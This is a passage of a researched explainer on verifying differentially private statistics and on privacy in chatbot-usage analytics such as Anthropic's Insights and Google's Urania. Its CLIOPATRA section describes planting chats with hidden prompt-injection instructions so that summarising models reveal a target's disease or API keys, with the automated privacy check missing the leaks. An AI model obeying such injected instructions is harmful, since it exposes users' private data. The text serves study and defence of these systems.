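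The attack uses Intel-specific features, so it doesn't transfer directly to Recorder's AMD machines. It is more relevant to Google's plans, because Cheu and colleagues want to add Intel TDX and Recorder already uses a Gemma 3 model.

*TDXRay* (2026) reports Intel's reply that developers can prevent the attack by following its guidance on side channels. Hornetz and colleagues partly agree, since they built a tokenizer whose memory-access pattern doesn't depend on the text, with an acceptable loss of speed. But this protects only the tokenizer, and developers would have to treat every other program that handles private data with the same care. AMD, Intel and Arm all make developers responsible for handling leaks through memory-access patterns and caches.

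*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan chips. A flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware let the researchers run their own code on its built-in security processor. A second flaw, BadFuse, then let them read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Someone with that seed could forge attestations without opening the server. Google says that Recorder uses SEV-SNP but doesn't say which generation of chip, so it is unclear whether this attack applies to it.

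### Giving the hardware less to protect

Google doesn't claim that TEEs are secure enough on their own. Lagzdin and Ramage say their guarantee is "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs". In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova cited SNPeek and TDXRay and argued that users' data should stay private even if the TEE fails. For this reason, Google runs its single-message secure aggregation inside a TEE.

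This works for sums, but Recorder's language model has to read the transcripts, so the TEE must decrypt them first. Someone who broke into the TEE could read Anna's whole memo. To use secure aggregation here, her phone would have to label the memo and upload only the encrypted label. Google would then have to use the small models it wanted to avoid.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a Meta system that does more of the work on the phone. Phones run the database queries themselves and upload only the results. The TEE adds these up, drops small groups and adds noise, and the designers kept its code simple so that others could audit it. Analysts can also choose to have the phones add the noise, and a phone checks the privacy settings before it accepts a query. An attacker who broke into this TEE would find answers to specific questions rather than whole transcripts, although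 a single answer can still be sensitive. But analysts can run only queries that a phone can compute. Zhang and colleagues note that the PAPAYA paper does not discuss protection against side channels and that Meta has not released the code. Outsiders can therefore inspect much less of PAPAYA than of Google's system. PAPAYA also runs on Intel SGX, the technology from which the WireTap and TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys.

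## Proving that the total and its noise were computed correctly

Attestation shows which program added the noise to a total, as long as nobody has broken the hardware. A cryptographic proof can show that the published figure was computed correctly, whatever machine produced it, but the noise makes such a proof hard to construct.

A service can blame the noise for a wrong total, and it can't reveal the noise without giving away the exact count. With a small epsilon, this excuse is plausible even to someone who knows the true total. At ε = 0.001 the typical error is about 1,400, so if 12,000 people had asked about epilepsy, a published figure of 11,000 would not look suspicious. The service could subtract 1,000 every week, and each figure would look normal while the year's total fell short by 52,000.

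Proofs also help honest publishers. In 2021 Alabama sued over the noise in the US census, claiming that it made the figures inaccurate. Biswas and Cormode cite the case to argue that publishers should be able to show that any loss of accuracy comes only from the noise that privacy requires.

### Noise with a hidden pattern

Running a noise program many times and checking that the results follow the stated distribution can miss bad noise. *GPM* (Sun and He, 2025) describes a noise generator that passes every feasible test of this kind but still reveals people's data.

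The altered program imitates the Gaussian mechanism, which adds noise from a bell curve to each figure in a list. For a histogram of 1,000 conditions, the mechanism draws 1,000 numbers, which together mark a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Over many draws, the real mechanism's points form a smooth cloud, while the altered program's points lie in thin parallel layers, like a stack of pancakes, so Sun and He call it the Gaussian pancake mechanism. The direction in which the layers are stacked is a secret key, known only to whoever planted the program and anyone they share it with.

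Someone with the key can measure the published histogram along the secret direction. Suppose the layers are 0.1 apart and the published histogram measures 7.34. An insurer that has the key and knows everyone's answers except Anna's calculates that the true histogram would measure 5.04 without her and 5.07 with her. The noise was therefore either 2.30 or 2.27. Only 2.30 lies on a layer, so Anna is not in the data. With honestly generated noise, the two values would be almost equally likely.

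A tester without the key sees nothing odd. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the secret one, and the layers blur into a smooth curve when measured along that random direction. Finding the pattern from any feasible number of samples is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. Willow's encryption relies on problems from the same family.

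Sun and He tried the attack on histograms with 256, 4,096 and 65,536 buckets, at advertised epsilons from 0.125 to 1. With thin enough layers, the key holder almost always identified which of two data sets the histogram came from. With honestly generated noise at ε = 0.125, an attacker could be right at most about 53% of the time. In the paper's worked examples, the real epsilon against the key holder was above 10,000. The noise was still about the right size, with an average error of 819 for 256 buckets at ε = 0.125, compared with 812 for honestly generated noise.

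The pattern stays hidden only in many dimensions, and Sun and He consider only lists of at least 256 figures. A single count has just one direction, so a tester could plot enough noise samples and see the layers. The attack therefore threatens a histogram of 1,000 conditions but not the weekly epilepsy count. Keeping the noise program away from users' data doesn't prevent the attack, because the program doesn't need to read that data. A software supplier could plant the pattern without the service finding out.

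One defence that adds little computation is to keep the size of the noise but give it a new random direction, which makes the key useless. The service should draw that direction with a different library, because a supplier that can tamper with the noise can also tamper with the new direction. Sun and He also recommend open-source software, formal verification of the code and cryptographic proofs.

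### Bugs in open-source noise software

Publishing the source code lets people find mistakes but doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Two of the affected libraries, Opacus and Diffprivlib, are among the three that Sun and He name as examples of transparent software.

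The audit runs a program twice, on two data sets that differ by one person. In the first run, it records the input and output of each noise-adding step. In the second run, it makes each of these steps return the recorded output, whatever the input. Everything else in the program should then behave identically, because the program may use private data only through the noise-adding steps. If the program takes a different branch or uses a different setting, it has leaked something about the extra person.

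The auditor also compares the inputs to each noise-adding step in the two runs. In one of the paper's examples, a program counts people, doubles the count and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. One extra person changes the doubled count by 2, so the noise is too small. This method assumes that the noise-adding function works. For untrusted functions, a slower version runs each one many times on both inputs and estimates the privacy loss from the outputs.

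| Library | What the code did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Cut extreme values down to the permitted range, then used the original values anyway | One extreme value could change the result by more than the noise can hide |
| Diffprivlib | Set the noise for part of a regression from only the lower end of the permitted range | With a range from 0 to 100, that part could get no noise |
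| Synthcity | Multiplied the noise by a difference that can be zero | Some settings switched the noise off |
| MOSTLY AI | Ran two noisy analyses on a column but charged the privacy budget for one | The real epsilon could be twice the reported one |
| Opacus | Used the exact number of records in its training settings | The size of the data set leaked where it should be private |
| dpmm | Took the range of possible values from the private data | One unusual record could change the range |

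These are ordinary programming mistakes, and most are in the code around the noise, not in the noise itself. Someone had reported a similar problem in Opacus more than two years earlier. The audit found no violations in several other programs, including Google's differentially private clustering and JAX Privacy. However, a clean result covers only the data and program paths that the auditors tried. They also stopped at the first bug they found in each implementation, so the same implementations may contain others.

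Neither version of the audit would be likely to catch noise from the Gaussian pancake mechanism. The faster version assumes the noise function is correct. The slower one tests the function's outputs, but the mechanism is designed to pass such tests. Cebere and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs, by contrast, show that a service ran the stated algorithm, but not that the algorithm is private. A proof that SmartNoise had run its code faithfully would have been valid despite the bug.

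### A count with proven noise

Biswas and Cormode show how a service can prove that it drew its noise honestly without revealing it. They use binomial noise, which is the number of heads in a fixed number of fair coin tosses. On average, half the tosses come up heads, so readers subtract half the number of tosses from the published figure.

The protocol uses Pedersen commitments, which have the form Com(x, r) = g^x · h^r for two public numbers g and h. A toy version takes g = 2 and h = 3, with arithmetic that wraps round at 23. (The powers of 2 and 3 then repeat every 11 steps, so the exponents wrap round at 11.) Three users hold 1, 0 and 1 and draw the random numbers 5, 2 and 8. They publish the commitments 3, 9 and 12 and send the values and random numbers to the service. The service then adds noise made from four coins:

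1. The service picks four private bits, 1, 0, 1 and 1. It publishes a commitment to each and proves in zero knowledge that each contains 0 or 1.
2. The service and an auditor together toss four public coins, which come up 0, 1, 1 and 0.
3. Where the coin is 1, the service flips its private bit. The noise bits are therefore 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the noise is 3.
4. The service adds the noise to the users' total of 2 and publishes 5. It also publishes the sum of all the random numbers, which is 8.

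| Private bit | Random number | Commitment | Public coin | Noise bit | Commitment to the noise bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

The auditor can fill in the last column without opening any commitments. If the coin is 0, the commitment stays the same. If it is 1, the auditor divides Com(1, 0) = 2 by the old commitment, which turns a commitment to v into one to 1 − v. For the second bit, 2 divided by 12 is 4, because 4 × 12 = 48 wraps to 2.

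Multiplying commitments adds the values inside them. The users' three commitments multiply to 2 and the four noise commitments multiply to 4, so the commitment to the noisy total is 2 × 4 = 8. The auditor compares this with the service's published numbers. Com(5, 8) = 2⁵ · 3⁸, which also wraps to 8, so the total passes. (The random numbers of flipped bits count as negative. The formula for this sum in Biswas and Cormode's paper leaves out the minus sign.)

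A reader subtracts the average noise of 2 and gets 3, one more than the true total. Four coins are far too few to protect anyone, but the steps are the same with thousands.

### Why neither side can choose the noise

If the service picks 1 for every private bit, each noise bit is the opposite of the public coin and therefore just as random. But the service must publish its commitments before anyone tosses a coin. If it knew in advance that the coins would be 0, 1, 1 and 0, it could pick 1, 0, 0 and 1 and get a noise of 4.

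The proofs that each private bit is 0 or 1 are just as important. Without them, the service could commit to 500 instead, which would add 500 to the total when the coin was 0 and subtract 499 when it was 1.

To toss a coin, the service and the auditor each commit to a random number. They then open both commitments and add the numbers, wrapping around if the sum passes the end of the range. A result in the lower half of the range counts as 0 and one in the upper half as 1. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the coin is fair if at least one of them chose at random. The auditor sees all the coins but can't work out the noise, because the service's private bits stay hidden.

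The service might also try to publish 4 instead of 5. It would then need a different random number that still gives the commitment 8. This is easy in the toy version, because Com(4, 4) is also 8. In a real system the numbers are so large that finding a match means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for today's computers. Such matches also keep the total secret, because every possible total gives the commitment 8 with some random number, so the commitment alone doesn't reveal which total was used.

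Biswas and Cormode prove that no protocol of this kind can be secure against both a publisher and a verifier with unlimited computing power, so designers have to assume that at least one of them has limited computing power.

Once the coins are public, the service knows the noise and could still claim a crash if it dislikes the result. Biswas and Cormode don't count this as a breach, because the auditor notices and ignores the output. But if the auditor allows a restart, the service gets another draw of the noise, so a careful auditor would publish the number of attempts. Readers who took no part in the coin tosses also have to trust that the service and the auditor didn't agree on the coins beforehand.

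### Keeping the contributions from the server

In this version, the service reads every contribution. Biswas and Cormode also describe a version with several servers, where each user splits their contribution into secret shares and publishes a commitment to each share. Each server then runs the noise protocol on its shares, and anyone can combine the results.

The user's proof of input validity is public here, so a dishonest server can't make a valid contribution look invalid, as it can in Prio. The final check fails if a server leaves the contribution out. This approach takes about ten times as much computing per contribution as Prio's check.

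Each server's noise has to be enough to protect users by itself, because a dishonest server could tell the reader how much it added. With two servers, the typical error is therefore about 1.4 times as large as with one.

### What the proof costs

Biswas and Cormode timed the single-server protocol with a million contributions and 262,144 coins on an eight-core Apple computer. Creating the proofs for the private bits took 6.6 seconds, checking them took 6.7 seconds, and tossing the public coins took 5 seconds. Adding everything up and making the final check took less than half a second. These times don't include sending data over a network.

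Most of the cost depends on the number of coins, not the number of users. The paper's formula for the number of coins is

n = 100 · ln(2/δ) / ε²

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives about 2,400 coins, and creating the proofs would take less than a tenth of a second at the measured speed. The bigger drawback is the noise, which has a standard deviation of half the square root of n, or about 24, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at ε = 1. The formula requires more coins than necessary, so part of this gap comes from the analysis rather than the binomial noise.

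Halving epsilon quadruples the number of coins, and at ε = 0.001 the formula requires 2.4 billion. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) puts the total time for one count at over 30 minutes with this epsilon and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, but it could be much longer. Creating 2.4 billion bit proofs at the speed Biswas and Cormode measured would take about 17 hours. Few services would add this much noise if they were publishing only one count, but a service that divides a privacy budget of 1 equally among 1,000 counts has only 0.001 for each, in the simplest accounting.

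VDDP (verifiable distributed differential privacy) replaces the binomial noise with a whole-number version of Laplace noise. Each server subtracts one random number from another, building each from binary digits that it can draw independently. At ε = 1, the digit worth 1 is set with a probability of 26.9%, the digit worth 2 with 11.9% and the digit worth 4 with 1.8%. To get a probability of 26.9%, the server can toss eight fair coins, read the result as a number from 0 to 255 and set the digit if that number is below 69.

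A smaller epsilon requires a few more digits and more precise probabilities, so the number of coins grows slowly. With one server, the noise is about as small as ordinary Laplace noise.

Sun and He report that each server creates its proof 50 times faster than with the binomial protocol for large epsilons, and about 4,000,000 times faster for very small ones. They ran the tests at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ on 16 processor cores, and allowed the new protocol's epsilon to differ from the target by up to 5%. They estimated rather than measured the binomial protocol's times above 10⁷ milliseconds (about 2.8 hours). The largest speedup is probably based on such an estimate, because otherwise the new proof would take less than 2.5 milliseconds. For a service that publishes a few counts at ε = 1, the older protocol is already fast enough, so the new protocol's smaller noise may be a better reason to switch than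 its speed.

### Servers that cancel each other's noise

When several servers each add noise to a total, two of them can collude so that their noise always cancels. One server draws its noise from the right distribution, say 3, and secretly tells the other, which adds −3. Over many weeks, each server's noise follows the stated distribution exactly, so testing the servers one at a time would find nothing wrong. If they are the only two servers, the published total is exact.

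VDDP prevents this by making each server's noise depend on two seeds, numbers from which a program generates a long series of random bits. Each server first commits to a secret seed. The auditor then gives each server an independently chosen public seed. Each server adds its two seeds, generates its noise from the sum and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly.

In arithmetic that wraps round at 101, two dishonest servers might agree on the secret seeds 30 and 71. If the auditor sends them 58 and 12, the combined seeds are 88 and 83. The combined seeds don't keep any relationship the servers planned, because the auditor's seeds are independent of each other and arrive only after the servers have committed to their own. The auditor can't work out the noise, because each server's own seed stays secret.

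This depends on the auditor choosing the seeds honestly. Sun and He assume that the auditor follows the protocol but may be curious about users' data and may share information with some servers. An auditor who helped the servers cheat could choose seeds that restore the cancellation.

The proof also rules out pancake noise, because each server must compute its noise with a fixed, public procedure and can't produce a valid proof with any other noise. In the basic version, users split their data into shares for all the servers, so if one server fails its proof, their contributions become unusable. Sun and He suggest that users send shares to only some of the servers, so that one failure affects fewer people.

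The same methods can verify polls and medians. A poll with several options is a histogram, so the servers can prove separately that the noise on each option was computed correctly. Anyone can estimate a median from a verified histogram without using more of the privacy budget. More accurate median methods choose the answer directly from the data, which takes several rounds of communication between the servers. Sun and He leave verifying these methods to future work.

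### Totals that any reader can check

The noise proof connects the published figure to a set of commitments, but it is useful to outsiders only if they know these are the users' real commitments. The simplest solution is to publish the whole list.

In the toy example, the list contains 3, 9 and 12. Anna, the first user, keeps her value 1 and her random number 5, so she can compute Com(1, 5) = 3 and look for it on the list. Anyone else can multiply the numbers on the list and check that the published total opens the product. A reader who accepts the bit proofs and the coin tosses can then verify the noisy total without seeing anyone's answer.

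Everyone has to see the same list. Otherwise, the service could show Anna a version with her commitment and give the auditor a version without it. Several designs therefore use a blockchain or another public ledger. At 32 bytes per commitment, a list for a million users is 32 megabytes, which is little for an auditor but a lot for every phone to download each week.

*Masquerade*, by Mouris and Tsoutsos, divides the work between a curator and an analyst. Users encrypt their values so that only the analyst can decrypt them, and send them to the curator. Multiplying the encrypted values adds the underlying numbers, so the curator can compute an encrypted total without reading any of them. Each user also publishes a commitment to their encrypted value on a ledger. The analyst checks the encrypted total against the combined commitments before decrypting it, and any outsider can repeat the check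 later.

This basic version doesn't prove that users' values are valid. In a variant called zk-Masquerade, users publish the encrypted values themselves, with proofs that each is in the permitted range or set. The curator and the analyst each hold part of the decryption key and decrypt only if they have computed the same encrypted total. Palazzo and colleagues point out that Masquerade guarantees neither privacy nor a correct total if the curator and the analyst collude. Users therefore have to trust the two organisations not to collude, as they do with Prio.

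*VPAS* (Alghazwi, Davies-Batista and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for two separate operators. The contributors create a joint encryption key, and each keeps a part of the matching private key. They publish proofs that their data are valid and that they followed the protocol, and anyone can check these proofs on a blockchain. The rules for valid data can be more complicated than a permitted range. Alghazwi and colleagues tested the system on genetic data, where researchers might count how many people carry a particular variant. The proofs require about a tenth as much computing from contributors as a conventional general-purpose proof.

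Every contributor has to take part again to release the result. This is realistic for twenty hospitals sharing statistics but not for a million phones, since a single offline phone would block the total.

The protocol of Palazzo and colleagues replaces the list with a single signature on the total, which takes the same time to check for a hundred users as for a million. Each user's signature contains hidden keys, which the trusted dealer chose to add up to zero across all users. The keys cancel only if every user's signature is included, so the aggregator can't omit anyone without invalidating the result. An extension lets users leave without a new setup for everyone else.

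The short check requires a lot of work beforehand. To prevent forgery by an aggregator that colludes with up to k users, each user needs k others to help create the signature. If a million users want protection against 1,000 dishonest ones, they must produce a billion partial signatures for each total. Palazzo and colleagues give smart electricity meters and medical data as uses. The signature covers the exact sum, so a service publishing a noisy total would have to prove separately that it computed the noise correctly.

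| Design | What outsiders check | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Cormode | A list of commitments, and proofs about the noise | The service and the auditor don't rig the coins together |
| Masquerade | A list of commitments on a ledger | The curator and the analyst don't collude |
| VPAS | Proofs on a blockchain | Every contributor helps to release the result |
| Palazzo and colleagues | One signature | The dealer is honest, and no more than k users are dishonest |

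### Who should have been counted

A public list shows which contributions the service counted, but not which ones it left out. If the service leaves out Anna's commitment, only she can notice. To prove the omission, she would need a signed receipt for her commitment, and a service that wanted to exclude her could refuse to issue one.

A few checks can reveal a large omission. Suppose the service drops 3,000 of a million contributions at random. If 100 randomly chosen users check the list, the chance that at least one finds their commitment missing is 26%. With 1,000 users, it is 95%. A service that can guess who never checks could leave out only those people, so an auditor should choose the users rather than rely on volunteers.

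Checks by contributors also miss anyone whose phone never created a commitment. The app might skip people who use a certain language or who complained to a regulator. Their absence leaves no gap in the list, and every proof about the total remains valid.

To detect this, an auditor needs an independent count of eligible users. If billing records show 1,000,000 active subscribers and the list has 940,000 commitments, 60,000 subscribers are missing from the list. Some may have opted out or been offline, and the auditor can ask for those numbers too. If the service can replace missing people with invented ones, the counts can match even when the list is wrong, so the auditor would ideally compare the list with a register of eligible accounts. A free chatbot that people can use without an account may have no such register, and often only the company that publishes the total knows how many users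 it has.

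## Counting what people use a chatbot for

A weekly epilepsy count needs a 0 or a 1 from each user, so a chatbot company has to decide whether a message such as "I blacked out on the bus again, do I have to tell my boss?" is a question about epilepsy. Companies leave this decision to a language model, because people can't read millions of conversations and users wouldn't want them to. Users' privacy then depends on whether the model keeps private details out of its output, and the accuracy of the published total depends on whether the model's labels are right.

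Anthropic studies conversations with its chatbot, Claude, using a tool called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described the tool under its former name, Clio.

### From conversations to groups

Suppose Anna asks Claude whether she can drive after a change in her epilepsy medicine, and Anthropic's random sample includes her conversation. The analysis has five stages:

1. A model reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wants help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For Anna, it might write "The user asked about driving after a change in epilepsy medication."
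2. The software turns this sentence into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and groups it with sentences that have similar numbers. (Multiple-choice answers need no grouping, so the software just counts them.)
3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the sentences in each remaining group, along with similar sentences from outside it, and writes a title and a short description. Its instructions also forbid private information.
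5. A model rates each description from 1, if it could identify one person, to 5, if it could identify nobody. The software removes descriptions with low ratings. A description that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people gets a 3, which is acceptable.

Analysts see the titles, descriptions and sizes of the groups, but not the conversations. One title from 2024 is "Roleplay as Dungeon Master for tabletop RPG adventures". Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

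Insights protects users from analysts and readers, but not from Anthropic, which already has the conversations. Anthropic also uses a separate version to find misuse that omits the minimum group size and the final privacy check. According to *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, its results can be traced to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff may see them.

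### Protection without a bound

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy of the system on 5,000 conversations. A language model flagged private information in about 10% of the conversations, about 1.5% of the sentences from the first stage and none of the group descriptions. On 1,237 test examples, about half of them with invented private details, the model was right 98% of the time.

The test measured how much leaks when nobody is attacking the system. It doesn't establish a limit on how much Anna's conversation can change the published text, so Insights has no epsilon. Tamkin and colleagues write that differential privacy is difficult to apply to rich descriptions, and rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection. A model usually leaves out names when instructed to, and a large group usually hides its members, but neither is guaranteed.

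The minimum group size does not always conceal what is in a small category. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system hides the third category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

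### Three outside teams and an audit

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams design studies with Insights. A Stanford team studied how people work with Claude, an Oxford team studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The teams received only the results.

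Anthropic's staff read every group title and description before passing them on, and removed or edited a few.

| Team | Source of the conversations | Groups removed or edited | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, a programming tool | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most of the groups that described misuse and withheld those that showed how users had got around its safeguards. The Oxford figures leave out one question, whose results Anthropic removed completely for a reason unrelated to privacy.

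Anthropic also asked a privacy lab at Imperial College London to attack the results. The lab had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more, and a document listing the harms that Anthropic wanted to prevent. The harms included linking a named person to a conversation and inferring that someone has a serious medical condition.

The auditors could not identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't consider this a breach, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and reduce the copying of distinctive phrases.

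The audit is good evidence that a determined reader would struggle to identify anyone from these particular results. But the auditors started from finished groups, so they could not test an attacker who adds conversations before Anthropic takes its sample.

### Planting chats next to a target

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that kind of attacker. They attacked a local copy of the system, built from the published description, rather than Anthropic's servers or real users. Their targets were 100 synthetic medical chats, each mentioning a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. They mixed each one with 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

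The attacker wants to find out the target's disease. They know the target's age, gender and one symptom, which models the system uses, its minimum group size, and the 47 diseases the target might have.

The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, so that the software groups them together. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, meant to make the models that process them include the disease in the group's description. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats. The software then keeps the group only if one more conversation joins it, and that conversation is probably the target's. The minimum size is supposed to hide Anna among 49 other people, but the attacker wrote all the other chats.

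The table shows the results when the attacker answers only if a description names the disease. For comparison, the last column shows how often a language model guessed the disease correctly from the age, gender and symptom alone.

| Models in the copied system | Targets for which the attacker had an answer | Answers that were right | Right by guessing, for the same targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
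| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

The paper's headline figure, extraction from up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision, is therefore for Qwen. The Claude figure is more relevant to Anthropic, though the copy could not match the original exactly because one of the 2024 Claude models was no longer available. The attack often failed early with Claude because the first model left the disease out of its sentence for about half of the targets.

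The attack gets harder as the sample grows, because the target's chat is more likely to end up in some other group. With the Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. All the answers were right, but 2% is only two targets, too few to show that the attack is always right at that size. The pilot's samples were two and a half times as large as the largest of these.

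Annamalai and colleagues gave the automated privacy check 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half got the best rating, 5 out of 5. The explanations the model generated were that the descriptions named nobody and that age, gender and common illnesses are generic facts. Each fact is generic on its own, but together they can identify one person to someone who already knows some of them.

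A similar attack on programming chats recovered API keys, which are passwords for online services, from 56 of 100 conversations with the Claude models. This test was easier for the attacker because the target chats included a request to keep the key unchanged.

### Whether it would work on the real system

In the threat model in the same appendix, Anthropic calls this attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the sampling window only after a study, so the attacker has to plant chats without knowing when sampling will happen or what the researchers will ask. The planted chats then have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough group and get past both the automated check and a human reviewer.

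Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside teams, and people they know, may have the information the attacker needs. METR's study, for example, needed conversations from before and after the release of a Claude model, so anyone who knew about the plan could have guessed roughly when to plant chats. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that the system's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, possibly millions, and that Anthropic itself reports such activity.

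Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes "industrial-scale campaigns", often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, that copy Claude's abilities into rival models. A well-funded group can therefore plant chats in large numbers, although Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by 90 to 99%. However, a company copying Claude can use almost any conversation, while the attacker in the CLIOPATRA study needs a particular one to be in the sample.

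Sampling is the strongest point in Anthropic's favour. Suppose users have 100 million conversations during the sampling window and Anthropic samples 250,000, or one in 400. An attacker who plants 20,000 chats can get about 50 of them into the sample. But if Anna has only one relevant conversation, its chance of being sampled is still one in 400, and planting more chats doesn't raise it. An attacker who targets Anna in particular would therefore almost always fail, but one who would accept any of 10,000 possible victims could expect about 25 of them to be in the sample. Annamalai and colleagues did not test an attack on many people at once.

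Because chats are sampled at random, the attacker also can't control exactly how many planted chats are included. If too many are, the group is kept even without Anna's chat. The larger model also reads only a sample of the sentences in a group. In the copied system it read 50, so with 1,000 planted chats in the group, there is only about a 5% chance that it would read Anna's.

The effect of human review is less clear. Annamalai and colleagues made a version of the attack whose descriptions look like ordinary requests for help with a research paper on the disease. With the Claude models, it worked almost as often as the undisguised version, and only about 15% of the descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms. They didn't show these descriptions to human reviewers, so it isn't known how many would pass.

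The experiments show that one attack can defeat all the automated layers together, and that the final privacy check can't be relied on to detect it. Whether anyone could extract a real user's illness from Anthropic's published results is still an open question, which the Imperial audit doesn't settle because it tested a different attacker.

In *Research highlight*, Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, concedes that Anthropic may not need differential privacy in practice, because it samples conversations and doesn't share the data publicly. But he objects that the original paper didn't rely on either safeguard and presented the design as private in itself. The second safeguard has since weakened, because Anthropic published the pilot's groups in August 2026.

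### Writing summaries from keywords only

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an alternative from Google researchers, does have an epsilon. It adds noise at each point where information from conversations could reach the published text.

Like Insights, Urania first has a model summarise each conversation, then turns the summary into numbers. It uses a differentially private algorithm to find the centres of the groups and assigns each conversation to the group with the nearest centre. It then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that seem too small.

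Next, a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Anna's might be "health", "medication" and "driving". Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. Finally, a model writes the group's description from these keywords, without access to any conversations.

An attacker can still plant chats, but a hidden instruction in a chat can't reach the model that writes the description. It can only influence which five keywords that chat contributes. Knop and Liu (2025) go too far in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* when they conclude that prompt injection can't make the model reveal sensitive data. A keyword such as "epilepsy" can be sensitive in itself, and only the noise hides whether it came from Anna. How well it does so depends on epsilon.

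Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public collection of chats. Because Anthropic's code is not public, they compared Urania with their own simplified version of Insights, which adds no noise. The totals below combine the epsilons for grouping, keyword counts, group sizes and the keyword list.

| Total epsilon | Topics shared with the unprotected version | How often a language model preferred Urania's summary |
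|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not tested |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

Even the strictest setting gives fairly weak protection. At ε = 5, an insurer who thought there was a 1% chance that Anna had asked about epilepsy could justify raising that estimate to 60%. At ε = 14, the formal limit allows near certainty. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so it is weaker for someone who has several conversations about epilepsy.

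Most of the loss in quality comes from the private grouping. As epsilon falls, the algorithm finds fewer useful centres, and the number of groups drops from about 3,700 to about 300. The keyword counts also become less accurate. Each conversation can add five keywords, so the noise must be large enough to hide five changes. In the strictest setting, its typical size is about 7, which is enough to push an irrelevant keyword above a relevant one in a small group.

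The language model's preference for Urania's summaries is surprising, but it is probably weak evidence of their usefulness. When the model scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected system filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice this loss of detail more than a model does.

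Knop and Liu also tried to detect whether a data set of 100 conversations included one particular medical conversation. Their detector scored 0.58 against the unprotected system and 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21, where random guessing would score 0.5. They call Urania's protection "significantly stronger" on this evidence, but with 200 runs, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

The CLIOPATRA attack is a better test. Annamalai and colleagues ran it against a version of Urania that used the list of possible diseases as its keywords. With the Claude models, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against the copy of Insights. With Qwen at ε = 50, they were still always right. The noise therefore helps even when the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, but not reliably. (Kairouz, who works at Google, is an author of both papers.)

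Urania has this drawback because it has to discover topics that nobody listed in advance. A service that already knows its categories can avoid most of it. If each conversation gets one label from a fixed list, the service can add noise directly to the counts, with a typical error of 1.4 conversations at ε = 1. The multiple-choice questions in Insights already use fixed lists of labels, but Insights doesn't add noise to the counts.

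### When the labels are wrong

A proof or an attestation can show that a given model, with given instructions, labelled the conversations, as Google's hardware does for Recorder's transcripts, but it can't show that the labels are right. If a model mistakes fainting for epilepsy, it will make the same mistake inside a TEE, and every proof about the resulting total will still be valid.

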